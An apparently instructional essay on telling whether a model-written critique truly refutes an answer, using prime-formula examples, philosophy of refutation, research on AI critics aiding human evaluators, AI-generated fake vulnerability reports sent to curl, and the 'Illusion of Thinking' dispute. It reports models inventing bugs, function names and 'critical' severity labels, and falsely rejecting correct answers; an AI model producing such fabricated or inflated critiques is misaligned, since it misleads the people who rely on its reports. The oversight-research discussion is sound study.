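# How to tell whether a model-written critique refutes an answer or only appears to

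## What it takes for a critique to refute an answer

A *critic* is a language model that writes a *critique*, a text containing one or more complaints that an answer, or a step in it, is wrong or inadequate. Each complaint that can be checked on its own is an *objection*. The *judge* is the person or model that reads the answer and the critique and decides whether the answer stands.

Developers want critics because people cannot check everything. Much of a language model's training relies on human ratings of its answers, so when raters overlook a bug or a false statement, training rewards answers that only look right. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) began this work at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, training models to find faults in short summaries. Paid labelers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, some unaided and some with up to eight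 model-written critiques on the screen. The aided labelers found about 50% more faults. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in it, aided labelers found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided labelers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to code from ChatGPT's training pipeline in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

The researchers in the 2022 experiment also had to distinguish real faults from plausible complaints, as every judge of critiques must. With help, labelers faulted 78% of the model's own summaries, against 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues concede that either better fault-finding or plausible complaints about sound summaries would produce these figures. They therefore turned to the hidden flaws, because whoever had hidden a flaw knew what a correct critique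 had to contain. These same people judged 71% of the aided labelers' critiques valid and 73% of the unaided ones. Help therefore did not make the labelers noticeably more gullible, but more than a quarter of the critiques failed either way. The researchers also made the critic produce a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, and scored the critique's worth separately, so the existence of a critique was not evidence that the answer was flawed.

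### The two-part standard

Two models answer a question about the formula n² + n + 41, which gives prime numbers for a surprisingly long run of values of n.

- Answer A: n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 upward.
- Answer B: n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39.

A critic returns the same objection to both: "n = 40 gives 1681 = 41²."

The objection's arithmetic is right, because 40² + 40 + 41 equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41. The value at n = 40 is therefore not prime, and answer A is false. Answer B does not cover n = 40, and it is true because all forty values it covers, from 41 to 1601, are prime. The objection is worded identically in both cases, so a judge who asks only whether it is correct will get answer B wrong.

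The judge therefore needs to know the *target claim*, the exact statement in the answer under attack. An objection refutes that claim if it meets two requirements. It must be true. And it must have *bearing*: if the objection were true, the target claim would have to be false. Write c for the target claim, o for the objection and K for the background facts that both sides accept. Then o refutes c when

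o is true, and K ∧ o ⊨ ¬c.

The sign ⊨ means "entails", so there is no possible situation in which K, o and c are all true. To refute answer A, K needs to contain only two facts: 40 is an integer from 0 upward, and the square of an integer above 1 is not prime. Together with the objection, these facts entail the negation of A. They do not entail the negation of answer B, because a person can consistently accept all of this and still hold that the formula yields primes up to n = 39.

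An objection can also have bearing but be false. "n = 39 gives 1601, which is divisible by 7" would refute answer B if it were true, but dividing 1601 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5. An objection that reads like a refutation but is false, lacks bearing, or both is an *apparent refutation*.

K should contain the definitions, the givens of the question and the undisputed facts, except any that settle whether the objection itself is true. If K contained every fact of arithmetic, it would include the fact that 7 does not divide 1601, which contradicts the objection. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so every false arithmetical objection would count as bearing on every claim. K should also exclude any premise that the objection needs to reach the target claim but that the critic never states and the answerer would dispute. Such a premise is part of the objection, and the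 judge has to check it too.

### Aristotle's definition and Pollock's defeaters

The requirement that a refutation bear on the claim it attacks dates back at least to Aristotle. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on arguments that only seem to win a debate, he defines a refutation as reasoning to the contradictory of the other party's conclusion. The refuter must contradict the same attribute in reality, not merely in name. The contradiction must follow necessarily from propositions the other party has granted, other than the disputed point itself, and must hold in the same respect, relation, manner and time as the original assertion.

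If any of these conditions fails, the refutation is only apparent. Aristotle gives the example of a proof that the same thing is both double and not double. Two is double of one but not double of three, or a thing is double another in length but not in breadth. Every statement in these proofs is true, and none contradicts another. He says such a fallacy can also come from ignoring a limit of extent, which is why the n = 40 objection fails against answer B. His remedy is to compare the conclusion with its contradictory and check whether attribute, respect, relation, manner and time agree.

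Aristotle also says that the fault in an apparent refutation can lie in the proof, in the contradiction, or in both. This roughly matches the division between whether an objection is true and whether it bears on the answer. But he takes as premises whatever the other party grants in conversation, and he allows that an examiner may prove a false conclusion because the answerer is ignorant. That standard doesn't work for judging critiques, because a model that wrote a correct answer may well concede a false objection to it, and the concession is evidence only about the model.

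John Pollock, a philosopher who studied conclusions that further information can overturn, distinguishes two ways of attacking a claim. In an example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, a person has seen many swans, all of them white, and infers that all swans are white. A black swan is a *rebutting defeater* because it attacks the conclusion, and in this case it entails that the conclusion is false. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all swans are white. His report is also a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to deny the conclusion, even though ornithologists can be mistaken. Simon, whom the person trusts, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater* because it removes the reason for believing Herbert's statement without giving any reason to think it false, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

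The two-part standard is stricter than Pollock's notion of rebuttal. The black swan meets it, but Herbert's testimony does not. A critique such as "the official solution gives 12, not 14" is like Herbert's testimony. It is a good reason to recheck the answer, and a stronger one the more reliable official solutions are, but it doesn't refute the answer until someone has found out which number is right.

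An *undercutting objection* removes the support for a claim without showing the claim false. Philosophers still dispute how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter has force only when combined with a belief about what the attacked belief is based on, and Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock's account against Sturgeon. On either view, a judge of critiques has to find out what the claim is based on. If an answer gives two independent proofs of a claim and the objection undercuts only one, the other still supports the claim.

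### Conclusion, step, support and question

Objections strike at different places in an answer, and the damage differs accordingly. The polynomial supplies an example of each.

| Point of attack | Example | What the objection makes false | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Against answer A: "n = 40 gives 41²" | The answer itself | Whether a narrower claim holds |
| A step | Answer B comes with a proof that uses "every odd number below 1681 is prime"; the objection is "9 is odd and not prime" | That step | Whether answer B is true (it is) |
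| The support | Answer B rests on a test of n = 0 to 19; the objection is "the test leaves out n = 20 to 39" | The claim that the test establishes the answer | Whether answer B is true (it is) |
| The question | To "How many consecutive integers n give a prime?" a model answers 40; the objection is "if n may be negative, the run goes from −40 to 39 and the answer is 80" | The assumption that the question has one answer | Whether 40 is right on the reading the asker had in mind |

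All four example objections are true, and each refutes some claim once that claim is stated exactly. Judges go wrong when they apply the verdict on one claim to a different one, most often by extending the verdict on a step to the conclusion. Even for the argument itself, a false step can be either a *fatal error*, which makes the argument fail, or a *recoverable error*, which a small correction fixes.

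*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a contest where models attack one another's mathematics. A critic can claim *incorrectness*, meaning a specific error in the final answer or in the steps leading to it. It can claim *obscurity*, meaning that crucial steps are missing or too vague for anyone to check with reasonable effort. Or it can claim *ill-posedness*, meaning a defect in the question, such as two incompatible readings that lead to different answers. If the judges uphold an ill-posedness claim, the organisers drop the question and neither side scores. The answerer loses if they uphold either of the other claims. Penalising obscurity is sensible when ranking models, because a proof nobody can check is a poor proof, but it means that some losing answers may be true. A reader who wants to know which answers are false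 therefore has to separate losses for obscurity from losses for incorrectness.

Critiques that point out omissions need the same care. Most of the model-written critiques in the 2022 experiment concerned what a summary had left out. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should mention that the setting is a video game. The example rightly counts this critique as helpful, but the revised summary keeps the medieval kingdom and only adds that it is in *Minecraft*. The critique challenged the unstated claim that the summary covered what mattered about the setting, and refuted none of the summary's sentences. Helpfulness ratings of this sort therefore measure something broader than refutation, and a judge who rejects answers because of "helpful" critiques will reject some answers in which every sentence is true.

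### What a failed critique leaves open

Suppose the critic instead objects to answer A by claiming that n = 20 gives 461, which is divisible by 7. The judge rightly rejects this objection, since 7 × 66 is 462, but answer A is still false. The failure of one objection doesn't show whether the claim it attacked is true, because the claim may be false for a reason the critic never mentioned.

Pollock's swan example illustrates the same point. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, the swans observed so far support the belief that all swans are white as well as they did before. Discrediting Herbert adds no further support, and the belief is still false because some swans are black.

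Marro and colleagues note that verified evidence of an error shows that an answer is wrong, while the absence of such evidence shows only that the critics and verifier did not establish an error with the effort available. Their data give some idea of how many errors go undetected. They collected pairs of answers to the same question in which neither answer had been refuted, and had a strong model, GPT-5.4-high, look for pairs that could not both be true. It found 160 among 3,779, or 4.23%. If the classifier is right and the questions are sound, at least one answer in each of those pairs is false despite having survived critique. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that involved the old and weak GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. This count misses any case where both models made the same mistake, so it is weak evidence about errors that strong models share.

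A model may also detect that an answer is flawed but fail to identify the flaw in its critique. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by comparing two methods of picking the better of two summaries. One used the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had flaws, and the other used human ratings of how severe the flaws named in its critiques were. The verdicts worked better for summaries, and larger models did not close the gap. The critiques worked better on two of four artificial tasks, so the effect depends on the task. Where it occurs, a model can write a weak critique even though its overall verdict is correct.

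A critique that fails to refute an answer is more reassuring when the critic is good at finding errors. A critic's *precision* is the share of its objections that are real, and its *recall* is the share of the real errors that it raises. There is a tradeoff between the two. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques of code covered more of the serious problems but also contained more invented bugs and quibbles.

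When a critic has higher recall, fewer wrong answers are accepted. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right, the judge never errs, and the critic finds a real error in half of the wrong answers. The judge accepts 80 answers, and 20 of them are wrong. If the critic instead finds a real error in nine out of ten wrong answers, the judge accepts 64, and 4 of them are wrong. Poor precision gives a fallible judge more chances to commit a *false rejection*, which is to declare a correct answer wrong because of a critique.

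### The order of work

The contest run by Marro and colleagues has a useful format for the final decision on an objection. The verifier has limited time and effort, and returns *upheld*, *rejected* or *unresolved*. They require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds invalid evidence. No definition can guarantee soundness, but the steps below can help a judge achieve it.

1. **Fix the target claim.** Copy the statement from the answer with all its limits: the range of n, the date, the population, the "usually". If the objection attacks the support or the question, write the claim out ("the test establishes answer B", "the question has one answer").

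2. **Split the critique.** Separate the objections, so that a true one does not lend credit to a false one beside it. Each gets its own target claim and its own outcome.

3. **Test bearing.** Suppose that the objection is true and see whether the target claim could still be true. If it could, the objection does not refute the claim. This step comes before the test of truth because it is usually cheaper. To see that n = 40 lies outside the range from 0 to 39, a judge need not know what a prime is.

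4. **Test truth.** Look first for a *witness*, a piece of evidence that the judge can check without redoing the whole task, such as a counterexample or a failing test. The saving can be large. To confirm answer B a judge must establish that forty numbers are prime, and to refute answer A one multiplication is enough.

5. **Probe.** Where no witness settles the matter, question the critic, alter the answer and see whether the objection changes with it, or make the correction that the critic advises and see whether the result is better.

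6. **Record the outcome.** The objection is upheld if it is true and has bearing, and rejected if the judge has found it false or without bearing. Otherwise it is unresolved. Pollock has a case for this last outcome too: two equally reliable people come in from outside, one reports rain and the other denies it, and the reasonable course is to form no belief about the weather. A judge who runs out of time is in the same position and should not write "rejected". The entry names the target claim along with the outcome, so that "n = 40 gives 1681 = 41²" goes down as upheld against answer A and as rejected, for want of bearing, against answer B.

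## How an apparent refutation fails

Once the judge has written out the target claim and separated the objections, the same few failures recur. Some objections are false. Others are true but don't refute the target claim, and these are harder to catch because checking the facts only confirms them. A few are too vague to test, and sometimes there are so many objections that nobody tests them all.

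### False premises and lucky verdicts

The objection "n = 20 gives 461 = 17 × 27" rests on a *false premise*, because 17 × 27 is 459 and 461 is prime. It would refute answer A if it were true, since a factorisation at any value in A's range is enough, but it fails the first half of the standard. The quickest way to expose a false premise is to check the easiest detail. Here the judge needs only the last digits, because 7 × 7 ends in 9 and so 17 × 27 cannot end in 1. In other subjects, the easiest detail to check may be a quotation, a date or the name of a function in a program.

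This critic's conclusion that answer A is false is a *correct verdict reached for a wrong reason*. A reason can fail the standard by being false or by being irrelevant. For example, "nobody has proved answer A" would lead to the same verdict and is true, but it has no bearing on whether A is false. A quick test is to apply the reason to a similar claim that the judge already knows is true. Answer B is true and also covers n = 20, so the claimed factorisation there must be wrong. "n = 40 gives 41²" passes this test because B does not cover n = 40.

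A correct verdict reached by luck is enough for a judge who only wants to know whether A is false, but not for anyone who relies on the reason. A writer who believes that n = 20 fails may cut the range to 0 to 19 and lose twenty valid values, while one who learns that n = 40 fails will cut it to 0 to 39, which is answer B. A developer who rewards critics only for their verdicts will also reward invented factorisations.

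### True statements that miss the claim

The objection "n = 40 gives 41²" has no bearing on answer B because B's claim does not cover n = 40. It is a *counterexample outside the claim's domain*, and the quickest way to spot one is to check whether the example meets all of the claim's conditions.

Mathematicians now see this failure in machine-made disproofs. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) mentions a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines that group. The disproof is allegedly invalid because the AI system used a group with an infinite centre, which the conjecture excludes, without saying so.

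A valid counterexample to one claim may not refute related claims. Sra's collection includes a polynomial, found by GPT-5 Pro in January 2026, that is relevant to a group of problems posed by Borcea and Brändén. The problems concern the coefficients of certain polynomials when they are written as sums of standard building blocks. Under one conjectured bound, a particular coefficient can be at most 5 × 1,281 = 6,405. In this polynomial it is 7,125, so the bound is false. Another problem is whether such coefficients can be negative. This polynomial doesn't answer that question because all of its coefficients are positive. Sra answered it with a different polynomial, found by GPT-5.6 Pro in July, that has a coefficient of −2,972.

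With a *changed target*, the critic restates the claim and refutes the restatement. Three kinds of change are common:

- Scope. "The answer says that the formula always gives primes, but n = 40 gives 41²." Answer B contains no "always".
- Quantifier. An answer says that the formula gives a prime for most n below 100, which is true, and the critic produces one n for which it does not.
- Definition. "The value at n = 0 is 41, and 41 = (5 + 4i)(5 − 4i), so it is not prime." The multiplication is right, and 41 does factor among the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b. Answer B is about ordinary primes.

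None of the three objections bears on the original claim. A reader can catch them by comparing the critic's restatement with the copied sentence word by word. Sra applies a strict version of this rule and accepts a counterexample only if it preserves all the original hypotheses and quantifiers. He grants that a modified statement may be more natural, but a counterexample to it still doesn't count as refuting the original.

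A critic may also present a *missing step as a false conclusion*, as in "No proof is given, so answer B is false." The first half may well be true, but it only undercuts the argument for B. This error can be spotted because the premise describes the text ("does not justify", "never shows"), while the verdict describes the numbers. If the task was to prove B, the judge may uphold the objection that the answer fails to prove it. If the task was only to state a true range, the missing proof is a reason to check the range.

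A *true but immaterial complaint* is correct but doesn't undermine any claim that matters in the answer. "The variable should be k, since n usually stands for a fixed number" might be fair as a point of house style, but renaming the variable doesn't change any value of the formula. A reader can spot such a complaint by accepting it in full and checking whether any claim in the answer must then be dropped. The size of a complaint is a poor guide to whether it refutes the answer. If answer B had said "from 0 to 40", an objection to that one digit would look as fussy as the remark about k, but it would refute the answer.

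### Too vague to check, or too many

"The answer overlooks important edge cases" is *too vague to check*. It makes no definite claim, so the judge can't apply either half of the standard by testing whether the claim is true or whether it bears on the answer. One sign of this vagueness is that the sentence would fit almost any answer. It could be written about both A, which overlooks a case, and B, which doesn't, so it doesn't help a judge tell them apart. The judge should ask the critic for a specific case and, if it doesn't give one, record the objection as unresolved.

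*Many weak objections at once* can succeed where each would fail alone. Suppose a careful judge wrongly upholds an unsound objection 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. If a critic raises ten unsound objections to answer B, which is true, and one upheld objection is enough to reject it, the judge will reject it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tired judges will do worse, because they start to treat the length of the list as evidence. A quick check is to remove all but the strongest objection and see whether the verdict changes.

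That check has an exception. If an answer rests on two proofs, two objections that each undercut a different proof can together remove all its support. Objections can therefore add up if each one is sound and the judge can say how they combine.

### The vulnerability reports sent to curl

The maintainers of curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, have had to judge many unsound critiques in the form of security reports, which dispute the claim that a piece of code is safe. Curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, and language models made it very easy to write something that looked like such a report. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published a collection of these reports. Hackaday's *The cURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) describes intimidating vulnerabilities and seemingly clear exploits, none of which was real when a knowledgeable developer examined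 them.

Stenberg's *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports with invented vulnerabilities, made-up function names and false alarms over common functions such as strcpy. A report about a function that does not exist has a false premise, which a search of the code exposes. The strcpy reports take more work to check. strcpy, a C function, copies text without checking that it fits into the space set aside, so text that is too long can overwrite other data. If the surrounding code has already limited the length, the copy is safe. The code may therefore be safe even though it calls strcpy, and the maintainer has to read the surrounding code to find out.

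The stated severity did not help either. LWN recounts a talk in which Stenberg said that every report was labelled "critical", which he attributed to the hope of a reward. In a blog post excerpted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complains that some reporters twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability and then argue for it at great length. A report that labels a minor defect "critical" is an immaterial complaint about security, even if the defect exists.

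Reports arrived faster than the maintainers could clear them. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* says that in January 2026 the project had received seven submissions within sixteen hours and twenty since the start of the year. Those numbers are small for an automated system, but maintainers have to check each report by hand, while a model can write one in seconds.

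Curl's maintainers tried several remedies before they stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. They required reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. These remedies and the end of payments all dealt with who sent the reports and why, since the maintainers had no easier way to find out whether a report was true than to check it.

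### The comment on "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave these models four puzzles of adjustable size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. They concluded that the models fail to develop generalisable reasoning.

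Two of the puzzles matter here. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the first actor's own agent is also there.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, followed within the month. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Research* (2025) lists the reply's authors as Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and "C. Opus", a reference to Anthropic's model Claude Opus. In the second version, Lawsen (2025) explains that Claude deserved to be first author but that the preprint server's rules forbid it. The reply makes three main objections, which fare very differently under the two-part standard.

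The first is that the Tower of Hanoi models failed because they ran out of room. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and a move takes about ten. The original analysis assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves so far at every step. A solution with M moves would then need

10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens.

With M = 2ᴺ − 1, a budget of 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, so the formula seemed to explain the collapse.

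Its premise was false. Models write the final list once, so they need about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens plus some overhead, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. The list for eight disks has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. In the second version, Lawsen corrects the premise and a mix-up between five and ten tokens per move, and admits that most models failed well before the corrected limit. But he keeps the conclusion and now argues that the models must be choosing to stop early. As evidence he cites an output posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid writing too much.

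A model's decision to stop would explain a list that breaks off, but not a wrong move early in the list. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they saw such early errors, with the first failure on eight disks coming at around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not used, for only a few moves at a time and continuing from where it had got to. It still began to have trouble at around eight disks, and they conclude that output limits are not the whole cause. Self-imposed brevity may still account for some failures on the tallest stacks, but it does not explain why the collapse starts where it does.

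Four months later, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) still cited the comment for the withdrawn premise of quadratic token growth, although no model in that paper's own Tower of Hanoi runs ran out of its 30,000 tokens.

The second objection changes the task. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy but notes that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Even if the result holds up, a model that can write the program may still fail to carry out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had already put the algorithm into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point as they did without it. The objection therefore doesn't bear on the claim that models break down when they execute long sequences.

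The objection has more force against the broader claim about reasoning. In remarks reported by The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a model shows a working understanding of the puzzle when it offers a program in place of thousands of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools raise scores without improving the reasoning their tests were meant to measure. The two sides disagree about what "reasoning" means, and the program cannot settle that disagreement.

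The third objection is sound. Apple had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. With that boat, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs, so the models had received zeros on cases that had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirm this, and report that Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs when the boat had four seats. Apple's revised paper drops the larger cases, but it describes the problem as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics and does not say outright that those cases were unsolvable.

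The refutation applies only to the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues point out that their models mostly collapsed from three pairs onward, even though three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the early collapse may not hold for models other than those Apple tested. Lawsen also says that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but quotes no model that recognised one. A judge should uphold the point about impossible puzzles and leave the claim about recognising them unresolved.

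Many readers accepted the comment as a whole. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a detailed rebuttal. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025) quotes Lawsen's account of how he realized the problem. A researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality, so his satire did not stand out as satire. In November, Shin's journal-club post *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), named after the Apple paper, still discussed the comment as genuine work by Anthropic researchers. Shin added a correction six days later.

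Other readers rejected the whole comment. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls it an error-ridden joke and maintains that Apple was basically right. He is a long-standing critic of language models and has other arguments for that view. But the comment included a correct objection, and Apple changed its experiments.

### Why fluency and detail are poor signs

People trust a specific complaint because it usually takes a person some effort to make one. Someone who names a function and a line number has probably opened the file. A language model can name an invented function as easily as a real one, so the name is not evidence that the model read the file.

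Suppose that half of a critic's objections are sound, and that the critic includes precise details in 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. An objection with precise details is then sound with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the details give the judge almost no help in telling sound objections from unsound ones.

Fluency is also a poor sign that a critique refutes an answer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one reviewer model could solve almost none of the olympiad problems it was reviewing, but it still wrote fluent, carefully hedged prose. In the same experiment, a much more capable model reviewed its own work and rejected 18 of 52 correct answers.

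A good fit with known facts can also mislead. The quadratic formula in the comment on Apple's paper gave nearly the right size for the collapse, but the collapse was already public when the comment appeared. An explanation written to fit a known number deserves less credit for matching it than a prediction would.

Detail is still worth asking for because it makes an objection easier to check. A judge would have had to factor several numbers to dismiss "Some value around 20 is composite", but can dismiss "461 = 17 × 27" by checking only the last digit.

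### Clumsy critiques that are right

The opposite error is to reject a sound objection because of how it is written. The critique "doesnt work for 40 i think, you get a square" is hesitant and careless, but it refutes answer A, and the judge only has to supply the arithmetic.

A judge needs to take more care when an objection contains a small mistake. Suppose a critic writes, "n = 41 gives 41 × 42, because 41 divides every term." The product is wrong, since 41² + 41 + 41 is 41 × 43. But 41 does divide every term, so the value is not prime and answer A is still refuted. The judge should reject the equation, record the corrected objection as a separate entry, and uphold that entry. The judge cannot correct "461 = 17 × 27" in the same way, because 461 is prime. Switching to n = 40 would introduce an objection that the critic never raised.

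Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a critique also doesn't settle whether it is right. Lawsen says that he noticed the impossible River Crossing puzzles himself, and that the false assumption about token growth came from a human reader of a draft. Claude's original text had correctly assumed linear growth. Stenberg estimated that more than a hundred AI-assisted reports to curl had led to corrections, according to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Nobody knows what share of the total that is, but rejecting every report written with AI would have left those bugs in the code.

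## Splitting a critique into claims and testing each for contradiction

Model-written critiques rarely list their objections separately. They mix objections to the conclusion with objections to the evidence for it, and repeat the verdict in stronger words. The judge therefore has to rewrite the critique first, putting each objection next to the exact claim it disputes. This often settles whether the objection is relevant. When it doesn't, a language model can help by labelling whether the objection and the claim contradict each other.

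### Rewriting the critique

Suppose a model gives answer B with a reason: "n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39. I checked n = 0 to 19." A critic replies: "This answer is badly flawed. It checks only half the values, and the formula plainly breaks down, because n = 40 gives 1681 = 41². No polynomial can produce only primes anyway."

The judge fills in four fields for each objection.

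| Passage attacked | Target claim, with its scope | Objection in one sentence | If the objection were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked n = 0 to 19" | This check establishes that all values from n = 0 to 39 are prime | The check leaves out n = 20 to 39 | The check would not establish it, but the values could still all be prime |
| "prime for every integer n from 0 to 39" | The formula gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 | n = 40 gives 1681 = 41² | The claim could still be true |
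| The same | The same | No non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients gives a prime at every integer from 0 upward | The claim could still be true, because the first failure could come after 39 |

Only the first objection refutes its target, the claim about the check. "Badly flawed" has no row because it is a verdict without a reason. The last row also corrects the critic's own sentence, which is false because the constant polynomial 7 produces only primes. The judge rejects the original wording and records the corrected theorem as a separate entry.

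Quoting the passage from the answer keeps the judge from relying on the critic's paraphrase, which may misstate it. If the judge finds no passage to quote, either the critic has invented one or the complaint is about an omission. For an omission, the judge writes out the claim that it would make false, such as "the summary covers everything important about the setting."

The one-sentence objection should make sense to someone who has not read the critique, so the judge replaces "it" and "this step" with what they refer to. The judge should also delete any verdict. "n = 40 gives 41², so the answer is wrong" contradicts answer B, but only because of its last five words. Testing that sentence for contradiction shows only that the critic disagrees with the answer, which the judge already knew.

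Filling in the last field reveals vague or immaterial complaints before the judge checks the facts, because the judge will struggle to complete the sentence "if this is true, then the answer's claim that..." for such complaints.

### How small should the pieces be?

Researchers first split critiques into small pieces in order to score them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method called MetaCritique, which counts *atomic information units*, the smallest statements that convey a piece of information on their own. It works in three steps:

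1. GPT-4, then a leading model, writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
2. GPT-4 splits both the reference critique and the critique being scored into units.
3. GPT-4 labels each unit of the scored critique true or false, and checks whether the scored critique contains or implies each unit of the reference critique.

Precision is then the share of the critique's units that are true, and recall is the share of the reference units that it covers. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is high only if both are high:

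F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In one worked case, a question states that Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and asks which one. The answer under review says Kevin, which is wrong. A critique by Vicuna-33B, an older open model, calls the answer correct and asks for a clearer explanation. Five of its seven units are true and it covers two of the five reference units, so precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and recall is 2/5, or 0.40. The formula gives an F1 of 20/39, about 0.51. (The paper's own figure prints 10/39, which leaves out the factor of 2.)

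This critique calls a wrong answer right but still gets a precision of 0.71, because every unit counts equally and the true ones include facts such as Nick being injured and confined to bed. MetaCritique's precision measures only whether units are true, so a critique of answer B that said "n = 40 gives 41²" and "1681 is odd" would score 100% without refuting anything. Precision here is therefore a weaker measure than the share of objections that are real.

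By this method, human-written critiques averaged 3.3 units, of which annotators judged 88% true, while critiques written by models of the time averaged 8.1 units, of which they judged 72% true. The average model critique therefore contained about twice as many true units as the average human one (5.8 against 2.9) and more than five times as many false ones (2.3 against 0.4).

GPT-4's true-or-false labels for single units of model-written critiques agreed with the annotators' labels 88% of the time, compared with 86% for a person who had not taken part in the annotation. Without a reference answer, its agreement fell to 81%. Even 88% is low if a judge needs every label to be right, because with eight units and independent mistakes, that happens only about 36% of the time (0.88⁸).

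Sun and colleagues also report that MetaCritique's F1 matched human judgment far better than a single GPT-4 rating from 1 to 7. On model-written critiques, the rank correlation was 0.90 for F1 and 0.38 for the single rating. This comparison favors MetaCritique because the human scores came from people who labelled the same units against the same GPT-4 references and then applied the same formula. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4 labels units much as people do, but not that the references were right. A critic that finds a real error missing from the reference critique gets no credit for it in recall.

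Atomic units are also often too small to be objections. In one example, the MetaCritique prompt takes a critique of an answer that suggested dusting bread with flour to sweeten it, and splits the critique into four claims, one of which is "Sugar is sweet." That claim is a reasonable unit for counting facts, but it can't refute the answer on its own. An objection should be the smallest group of statements that would by itself make the target claim false. If a judge splits it further, each fragment will seem harmless, and the judge can miss a sound objection.

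*MultiCritique* uses larger units, each describing exactly one flaw. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), four models criticised an answer whose sentences were numbered, which makes it easy to find the passage each unit refers to. Each unit gives the flaw's location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion violated, and the severity. These fields are close to what a judge needs, but they leave out the target claim with its scope and what follows if the description is true.

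GPT-4 then sorted the units into seven quality categories, each with a penalty set by human annotators. A correct unit gets no penalty, and criticising a flawless passage gets 5 points. A wrong description of a flaw or a harmful suggestion gets 4, a wrong criterion 2, and a wrong severity or an unhelpful suggestion 1. These penalties suit their purpose of collecting good critiques for training, but they don't separate real refutations from apparent ones. Suppose a critic objects to answer A that n = 40 gives 41² and suggests shortening the range to 0 to 45. The objection refutes answer A, but the wrong suggestion still adds 4 points, almost as many as an invented flaw would.

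### Natural language inference as a test of bearing

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding how one text, the *premise*, relates to another, the *hypothesis*. There are three possible labels:

- *Entailment*: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
- *Contradiction*: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false.
- *Neutral*: the premise settles the matter neither way.

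The contradiction label matches the definition of bearing, so a judge can use this task to test whether an objection would make a claim false.

1. **Use the target claim as the hypothesis**, copied with all its limits.
2. **Use the objection as the premise**, in one sentence and without the verdict.
3. **Add the background to the premise.** This is K in the two-part standard, cut down to what the objection relies on.
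4. **Ask for the label**, telling the model to suppose that the premise is true and not to assess whether it is.
5. **Swap the two texts and ask again**, keeping the background in place. If two statements cannot both be true, their order makes no difference, so a contradiction that vanishes after the swap is suspect.
6. **Run a control.** Replace the objection with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal." The label should become neutral.

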